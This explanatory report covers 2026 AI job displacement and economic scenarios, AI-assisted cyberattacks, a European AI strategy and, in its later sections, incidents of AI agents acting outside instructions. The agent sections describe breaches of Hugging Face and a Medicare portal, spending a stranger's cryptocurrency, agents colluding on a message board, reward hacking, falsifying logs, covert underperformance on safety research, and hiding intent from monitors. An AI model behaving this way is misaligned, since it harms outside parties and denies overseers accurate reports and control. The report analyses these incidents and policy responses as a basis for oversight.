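These studies fit the Burning Glass account, in which jobs disappear because firms hire fewer people. Someone who never gets a first job as a programmer may not appear in the unemployment figures for programmers. The comparisons are imperfect, though, because exposure to AI overlaps with exposure to other shocks. Technology firms use a lot of AI, but they also overhired during the pandemic and suffered when borrowing became expensive.

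Earlier research on job losses also gives reason for caution. Massenkoff and McCrory recall a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. Economists still disagree about how many jobs industrial robots and Chinese imports destroyed. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody can say how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs it accounts for.

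### The "messy middle"

Molly Kinder, who has studied AI and work with Brookings and the Yale Budget Lab, uses "messy middle" to describe a long, hard period of job disruption that may come between today's mostly intact labour market and a world in which AI and robots can do almost everything. Kinder argues that Silicon Valley plans for that world, where the main question will be how to share enormous wealth, but not for the years or decades before it. Kinder treats the middle as a transition, but a middle future might also last indefinitely.

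Kinder expects the stage to be long because so much work is physical. An airport, for example, needs people to load bags, calm passengers whose flights have been cancelled and unclog toilets. Few of those jobs are likely to disappear within ten years. The early losses would fall on office and professional workers, who have some of the best-paid and most sought-after jobs in the economy.

Kinder cites American manufacturing as a precedent. It lost roughly 8 million jobs over about three decades, while the economy added more than five times as many elsewhere and living standards rose nationally. But many factory workers ended up in insecure jobs with lower pay, and their towns suffered from opioid addiction, early deaths and broken families. The political backlash continues. Professionals could lose a larger share of their pay. A worker who goes from a $60,000 factory job to a $35,000 warehouse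 job loses 42%, while a professional who goes from $250,000 to $50,000 loses 80%.

Kinder also expects politicians to react much faster this time, because displaced professionals would be their neighbours, relatives and donors. This seems right, but a fast reaction could produce a better safety net as well as the protectionism and crackdowns on AI that Kinder fears.

Kinder acknowledges that the argument rests on a proposed mechanism, and the data do not yet show widespread displacement. The government official and semiconductor engineer whose stories open the essay did not lose their jobs to AI. Cheaper legal work might also increase demand for lawyers. Kinder's most testable prediction is that law firms and consultancies might keep their partners but stop hiring most of the juniors who would have replaced them. The slowdown in hiring of young people is at least consistent with this.

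### Three possible economies in 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's in-house institute, estimates how large such a disruption might be. It models the US economy as a collection of tasks and multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of those for which people use it. In the extreme scenario, these shares are 50% and 60%, so AI affects 30% of all tasks. The paper then makes assumptions about how much more productive AI makes each task, how often AI replaces a person instead of helping one, and how quickly displaced workers find other jobs.

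| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
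| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

(Cognitive jobs are those in management, the professions, sales and offices.)

In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger than it would be without AI. Workers' share today is 60%, and 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60, so they earn about as much in total as they would have without AI. All the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

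Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the three scenarios. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the muted labour data of 2026 are compatible with all of them.

The results for physical work contradict Kinder's argument that wages in the trades would collapse if large numbers of lawyers and consultants retrained as plumbers. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers move into other jobs and wages for physical work still rise by a third, because AI makes office work cheap and leaves physical work as the bottleneck. This result depends on several favourable assumptions: robotics does not progress rapidly, a lawyer who becomes an electrician immediately earns what other electricians earn, and the economy can add machines and data centres fairly easily. When Korinek and colleagues made it harder to add machines and data centres, the average wage in the extreme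 scenario ended up 9% below the no-AI level instead of 10% above it.

Unemployment depends heavily on how quickly employers can cut pay. If wages adjust freely, pay in cognitive jobs falls by 42% in the extreme scenario, but unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6%. If wages are very rigid, pay hardly changes and unemployment among these workers reaches 24%. A government that tracked only the unemployment rate could therefore miss a steep fall in professional incomes.

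The model leaves out the fall in consumer spending that does so much damage in Transformation Economy. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists objections from the economists who reviewed a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible, or that AI might accelerate technological progress more than the model allows.

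### Policies to absorb job losses

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers urged policymakers to study AI's economic effects and put guardrails in place in advance. Governments have tried most of the available policies in some form, but rarely on the kinds of people AI may displace.

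The simplest policy is to send everyone money. Kinder objects that this cannot work while society still needs nurses, cleaners and builders. A payment large enough to replace a consultant's salary would remove the reason to do those jobs, but a smaller one would leave the consultant nearly as angry as before.

The first half of this dilemma applies only to very large payments. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than people who received $50 a month, and their employment rate was about two percentage points lower. But the trial was too small to affect cleaners' wages across a state, and recipients knew the money would end.

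The second half of the dilemma is harder to avoid. Paying $1,000 a month to some 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of today's GDP. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in their extreme scenario, where GDP is much larger, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would fully restore cognitive workers' income. That is about $4 trillion, so the universal payment would cost about four-fifths as much but give a displaced engineer only $12,000 a year. Universal payments would waste the most in Open Frontier, where many people find worse-paid work and others lose nothing.

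Unemployment insurance is better targeted, but the engineer in Kinder's essay used up the benefit after six months. Extending it would help someone who needs more time to find a similar job, but would do less for someone whose occupation is disappearing.

Wage insurance covers part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. A US programme offered it to workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, if the new job paid less than $50,000 a year. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the programme paid for itself. A randomised Canadian trial in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, found only a small effect on employment.

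This kind of insurance suits Open Frontier. It would fail in Transformation Economy, where half of displaced workers never find a job whose pay the government could top up. Insuring professionals would also be expensive. The official in Kinder's essay, who earned about $200,000, was considering a teaching job that paid around $80,000. Covering half the difference would cost $60,000 a year, so any cap acceptable to taxpayers would probably leave most of the loss uncovered.

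Retraining has a poor record overall, and Kinder ranks it among the worst-performing labour policies of the deindustrialisation period. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017), a large randomised evaluation of US federal programmes, found that access to funded training did not clearly raise earnings within 30 months. But *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials of programmes that prepared low-wage workers for specific industries, and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34%. The programmes screened applicants, so their success may not extend to everyone who loses a job.

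Workers who are retrained inside their firm don't have to find a new employer. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a Singaporean trade union scheme that had approved more than 700 projects by September 2025, over 70 of them involving AI. The union expected almost 10,000 workers to benefit, for example from pay rises averaging 5% above their normal increment. These expectations are not based on a comparison with similar workers. Such a scheme also depends on the employer wanting to keep its staff, so it suits Augmented Growth much better than Transformation Economy. All trainers need to know which jobs will still exist in a few years, which AI makes harder to predict.

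Governments need money for all of this, and much of their revenue comes from wages. In the extreme scenario, about 15% of GDP shifts from wages to capital income. A government could respond by taxing profits and investment income more heavily. Raising 9% of GDP would take about a sixth of all capital income, on top of existing taxes. That is a large tax, but capital income would be 81% higher than without AI. The gains are smaller relative to the losses in a variant where AI replaces many people but is only moderately more productive. Compensating cognitive workers would then take 84% of the growth.

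Kinder's doubt is political. Google co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada and spent tens of millions of dollars opposing a proposed California tax on billionaires. If rich people fight a state tax this hard before any mass displacement of workers, they may fight a much larger one even harder. The issue has at least reached officials in Europe. Gaveas (2026) reports in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* that the plan the EU's envoy for industrial AI presented on 30 November includes proposals to reform taxation and the welfare state.

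Alternatively, the public could own some of the capital. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a fund since the 1970s and pays every resident a yearly dividend. Jones and Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment. But in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, which shows that politicians can still reduce payments from a public fund.

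Timing is a bigger problem for an AI fund. Shares bought before a boom would pay for a lot of support in Transformation Economy, even for a country like Britain that cannot easily tax American companies. But a fund that bought near the peak would lose much of its value in the crash that Slow Burn describes. A fund that owned shares across the economy would be safer, and would still gain if hospitals and shops, rather than AI companies, ended up with most of the profits.

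### More attacks with familiar methods

Cyberattacks were the other large disruption in the 2026 data. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, though the centre did not regard them as novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

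Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. The article says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number of reports cannot establish this. One flaw in a widely used product can lead hundreds of organisations to report at once, and victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

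Both sources concern people who use AI to attack others. Agents that break into systems on their own initiative are a separate problem.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI also helps defenders find software flaws. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and in October 2026 they reported two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP released fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC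 Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

On the evidence available by then, the defenders did well. They found the flaws first, and large sites accepted some disruption to buy time. But smaller organisations may not have had anyone who knew they needed to act that day.

Once a fix is public, attackers can work back from it to the flaw, as the open-weight model GLM 5.3 did with Firefox, so defenders have to install it first. Suppose a hospital takes 20 days to install an update. If an attacker needs 30 days to turn the published fix into a working attack, the hospital has ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the same hospital is exposed for 19 days.

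AI can help the hospital too, but mostly with the quicker steps. A model may find a flaw and write the fix in hours. The hospital must still learn which of its machines contain the faulty software, check that the update does not break anything, and find a time when staff can do without them. Some medical devices depend for updates on a manufacturer that no longer supports them. Skipping the checks is also dangerous. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world.

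Defenders can also lack access to the best models. Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, first to selected American partners so that they could prepare. After months of negotiation, the EU's cybersecurity agency had obtained only a promise of access. On 12 June, the US government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company switched them off for all customers. European defenders lost access to these models, although neither step was aimed at Europe.

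In the long term, AI could still help defenders more than attackers. Software contains a finite number of flaws, and one fix can protect millions of users, so AI may eventually leave attackers with few flaws to find. This is more plausible for a self-updating web browser than for a water company's 20-year-old control systems. Until then, many organisations will have more known flaws than they have time to fix.

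### A European plan for resilience

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) attempts to plan for resilience across the continent. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group behind it. The group includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. It defines transformative AI as systems that change the economy, science and geopolitics much faster than any earlier technology.

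As Nič summarises it, the strategy rests on four premises, which the group itself calls contestable: transformative AI could arrive within a few years; access to the best models will then be vital for prosperity and sovereignty; Europe has no secure access; and it will therefore depend on decisions by foreign governments and companies.

Building a European rival to the leading AI companies would cost an estimated 800 billion euros in the first three years, and the group thinks a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst option. AI companies urgently need places to build data centres, so the group instead proposes that Europe offer them sites and electricity. In exchange, the companies would guarantee European customers the same access to their models as customers in their home countries, including early access for defenders. A company that broke the agreement could lose its favourable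 electricity supply.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one* that the aim is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI data centre capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030. Europe would have to much more than triple its capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. If world capacity quadrupled by 2030, Europe would need 12 times as much as it has now. According to medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026), Schnitzer puts the investment at about 1.3 trillion euros and says European companies cannot pay for it alone.

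The events of June expose a weakness in the trade. If the US government orders an American company to cut off foreigners, the company will probably obey, even if that breaks its contract with France or Germany. Data centres in Europe would make such an order more expensive for the company, and so perhaps less likely, but they could not prevent it. Europe's other source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. Threatening to withhold those machines might deter a cut-off, but it could also start a trade war that would leave Europe without chips or models.

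The strategy leaves out how to distribute the gains from AI, which the group regards as important but beyond its scope. It could therefore meet its goals and still leave displaced workers no better off. Data centres employ few people once running, and guaranteed access to good models might help European firms automate sooner.

Some of its more than 40 recommendations would be worthwhile even if transformative AI never came. Nič's examples are faster permits, more experts in government and protection against cyberattacks. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* likewise recommends AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure as an immediate step. The British finding that good practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks suggests starting with installing critical fixes faster, which is cheaper. Regulators could ask every hospital,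 bank and water company how many days it takes to install one, and pay first for help at the slowest.

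## Incidents and experiments in which AI agents acted outside their instructions

Apart from the cyberattacks by people using AI, some AI agents entered computer systems in 2026 that nobody had told them to touch. Most of these agents were being trained or tested inside AI companies, which keep records of what their agents do. The largest case, in which agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, is also the best documented.

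### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw to attack a practice target and retrieve a piece of secret data as proof of success. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure the most its models could do. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, and an internal research model, which was responsible for most of what followed.

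The trouble began two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. On 12 May another agent with a missing file left a note in a shared internal service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes, added their own, and used the service as a message board.

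By 26 May some agents were reaching the internet without permission. Around that time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed the message board and the internet access. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from agents had crashed the service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

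By the next day, agents had set up a new board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used it, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent other agents hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

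METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They therefore put most of their effort into making their answers look legitimate. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had.

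The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different records, but neither report makes this clear.

METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed almost nothing important to its conclusions. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so OpenAI is the only source for who noticed what and when.

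Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data were safe. On 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, which triggered an alert. They could read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July.

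Eight weeks had passed since the team first noticed the message board. By 27 June, people at OpenAI with the authority to stop the run had seen the board. But in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand its importance, because the information they needed had not reached them.

### Other cases, and how long they took to surface

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays that followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not email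 the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Even if OpenAI had noticed the breach immediately, the government would still have needed a better way to receive the warning.

Outsiders exposed another case. OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant wiki for German software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used the wiki to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, Fortune (2026) reports. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known for weeks but kept quiet because it considered the case similar to ones it had already disclosed.

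OpenAI then began publishing cases more systematically. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* covers the first six, which the company released on 16 September with a warning that the industry could not responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A month later the list had 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. Another spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a task. In both cases the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, then went ahead.

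Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face breach. On 30 July it announced that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

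In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less serious cases, some on American government websites. The company says these had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers one from July, in which a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

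The table gives the intervals for OpenAI cases with known dates.

| Case | Event (2026) | OpenAI noticed | Public learned | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board | 12 May | About 26 May (one team) | 5 August | 85 days |
| German wiki | From May | Weeks before disclosure | 4 September, from outside researchers | Over 3 months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | By 24 September | Up to 97 days |
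| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | By 16 October | Up to 112 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 10 days until OpenAI's statement |
| OpenAI's cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July | By 5 August | Up to 17 days |
| AI grader's attempt to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | Unknown | By 16 October | Up to 10 days |

(The Medicare date for the public is that of Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.)

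The fastest detection came when agents set off an alarm in OpenAI's own systems. Harm to outsiders took longer to notice, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing old runs. The short interval in the last row may not mean that detection improved, because a list from mid-October could include only those October cases that OpenAI had found within days.

OpenAI says it now monitors agents' written reasoning much more widely and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. It estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is encouraging, but a company that builds a monitor after an incident already knows what to look for. A better test would be how quickly the monitor catches a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.

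### Misaligned agents or careless companies

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI blamed the Hugging Face breach on the combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel called OpenAI's neglect of basic cybersecurity practices the "immediate lesson", but it was more concerned about the possibility that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

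Tucker and colleagues reply that the system did what its makers built it to do. In their view, OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its motives, since it is only text that is plausible given the training data and the situation. This objection is a problem for METR's account of why the agents attacked, which relies heavily on such text. It is less of a problem for the account of what the agents did, because Hugging Face's servers also recorded their actions.

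Both sides agree that OpenAI's environment was insecure. They disagree about whether better security and oversight would have fixed the underlying problem or only contained it.

Some of the evidence supports the interpretation that the company was careless. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that, without any change to the model, agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Even with the same reduction, about seven of the 700 attackers would have remained.

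Other findings suggest that the models were also at fault. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the target was real, its model Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. The Medicare case is evidence against this, at least for models without the usual safeguards, because OpenAI's agent was only supposed to research medical spending.

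OpenAI found that in one training task, an agent gained access to the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. Unauthorised probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. These findings are consistent with both the panel's reading, that training produced a misaligned goal, and Tucker and colleagues' reading, that a company rewarded the wrong thing.

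A more decisive experiment would put the same models in a sealed copy of the test, with proper security and full credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If almost all the agents reported impossible tasks honestly, the original set-up would be the main explanation for their earlier behaviour. If many still tried to deceive the scorer, better security would contain the deception but not stop agents from attempting it. The Decoder reports that METR has also called for investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's fixes address the cause.

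Evidence of misalignment would not clear a company of negligence, because the company chooses how to train its models as well as how to secure them. Several state attorneys general are already looking into the breach.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Experiments, unlike the incidents, can vary the model and its surroundings separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that did this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

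When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced much of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

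When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not always prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated. Agents may have treated the record partly as permission to cheat and partly as a worked example of how to pass.

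Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted one persistent cheat in each network, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. But warnings were much less effective once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. In one team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat had this label, compared with 20% when it had no label.

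The surroundings clearly mattered, since the same model behaved differently after small changes to the record or instructions. The model mattered too, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when shown an accepted cheat. This is evidence against the view that bad incentives alone explain misbehaviour. It does not show that Anthropic's models are generally more honest, because Vaid tested only one of them and notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

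Cheating carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Among fresh agents given only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Cheating therefore seems to persist mostly through what an agent has just read, so starting fresh agents often and keeping rejected cheats out of shared records might prevent much of the spread.

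All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The Hugging Face breach may have spread in a similar way, because agents there also joined after reading what others had posted. But their project was much longer and more elaborate, and nobody has run a controlled experiment on one like it.

### Poor work without a visible violation

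In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To test this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work would make AI more capable, but about 10% when told it would make AI safer. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

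The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some of the tasks were unpleasant out of context, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The model's reluctance is therefore less worrying than its failure to disclose it. A researcher who gets a refusal can rewrite the request or do the work by hand, but one who gets a weak result may conclude that the idea was bad. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

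The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap may not extend to less troubling safety work. If it did, companies that relied on AI for both safety and capabilities research would see safety fall behind even if they gave both the same computing power. With Astra's scores, they would get ten units of safety work for every 16 units of capabilities work. A company could check for this by regularly giving its models the same task under different descriptions.

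### Counting cases and stopping agents

The published cases do not show how often agents misbehave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. But METR collected the cases it could find, so the total depends on who looked and what companies chose to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers found additional websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had acted without permission.

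Dividing cases by runs does not help much either. Anthropic found four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. In the ExploitGym runs at OpenAI, 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined an unauthorised message board, or between 1% and 6%. These figures are for different kinds of misbehaviour, and most of Anthropic's transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for an attack. A useful rate would need to be for a specific model, task and set of safeguards, and include an estimate of how many cases the search missed.

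The Hugging Face breach also provides little evidence about whether people could stop more capable agents. Activity on the message board dropped after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, more than a week before OpenAI knew about the attack. METR could not establish why so many ended then. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down the research model's family within days, except for one version that it overlooked until 29 July. Under the loss-of-control playbook, the breach was probably a deviation, because the harm was limited and people could end it. But these agents had mostly tried to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers.

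The agents also wrote very openly about what they were doing in their reasoning, which let investigators reconstruct their plans. Companies could lose that advantage through their own training methods. In a 2025 experiment that Vaid cites, Baker and colleagues rewarded agents partly for reasoning that passed a monitor's check. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to.

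## The record of laws, audits and company commitments

Most of what the public knows about the agent incidents of 2026 comes from the companies involved. California, New York and Illinois now require some reporting, and the EU's rules, as written, go further. It is too early to judge the effects of most of these measures, but their wording already shows which of the incidents they would have covered.

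### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers frontier developers, defined as those that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and may not punish employees who warn of such risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

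Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely copies California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says developers there will also have 72 hours.

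Incident reports are supposed to give officials early warning, so that they can respond to small failures before a large one. How well this works depends on what counts as an incident. The bill text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists four cases:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage;
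- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes the first three in nearly the same words for California. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that California's law also covers models that deliberately evade safeguards.

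The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the provision about deception could have applied. The agents did falsify some records of their own actions, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue, and a court might accept, that fooling an automated scorer did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would almost certainly not have counted. The laws therefore leave out many of the small failures that would be most useful as warnings.

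The deadlines also start only once a developer knows about an incident. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. If the breach had been reportable, New York's rule would have required a report by about 15 August and California's by about 27 August. Those reports would have been due two to four weeks before OpenAI's email, but neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

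The public will see little of what companies report. New York exempts incident reports from freedom of information requests, and its first yearly summary, with anonymised totals, is due in 2028. California starts publishing similar summaries in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025).

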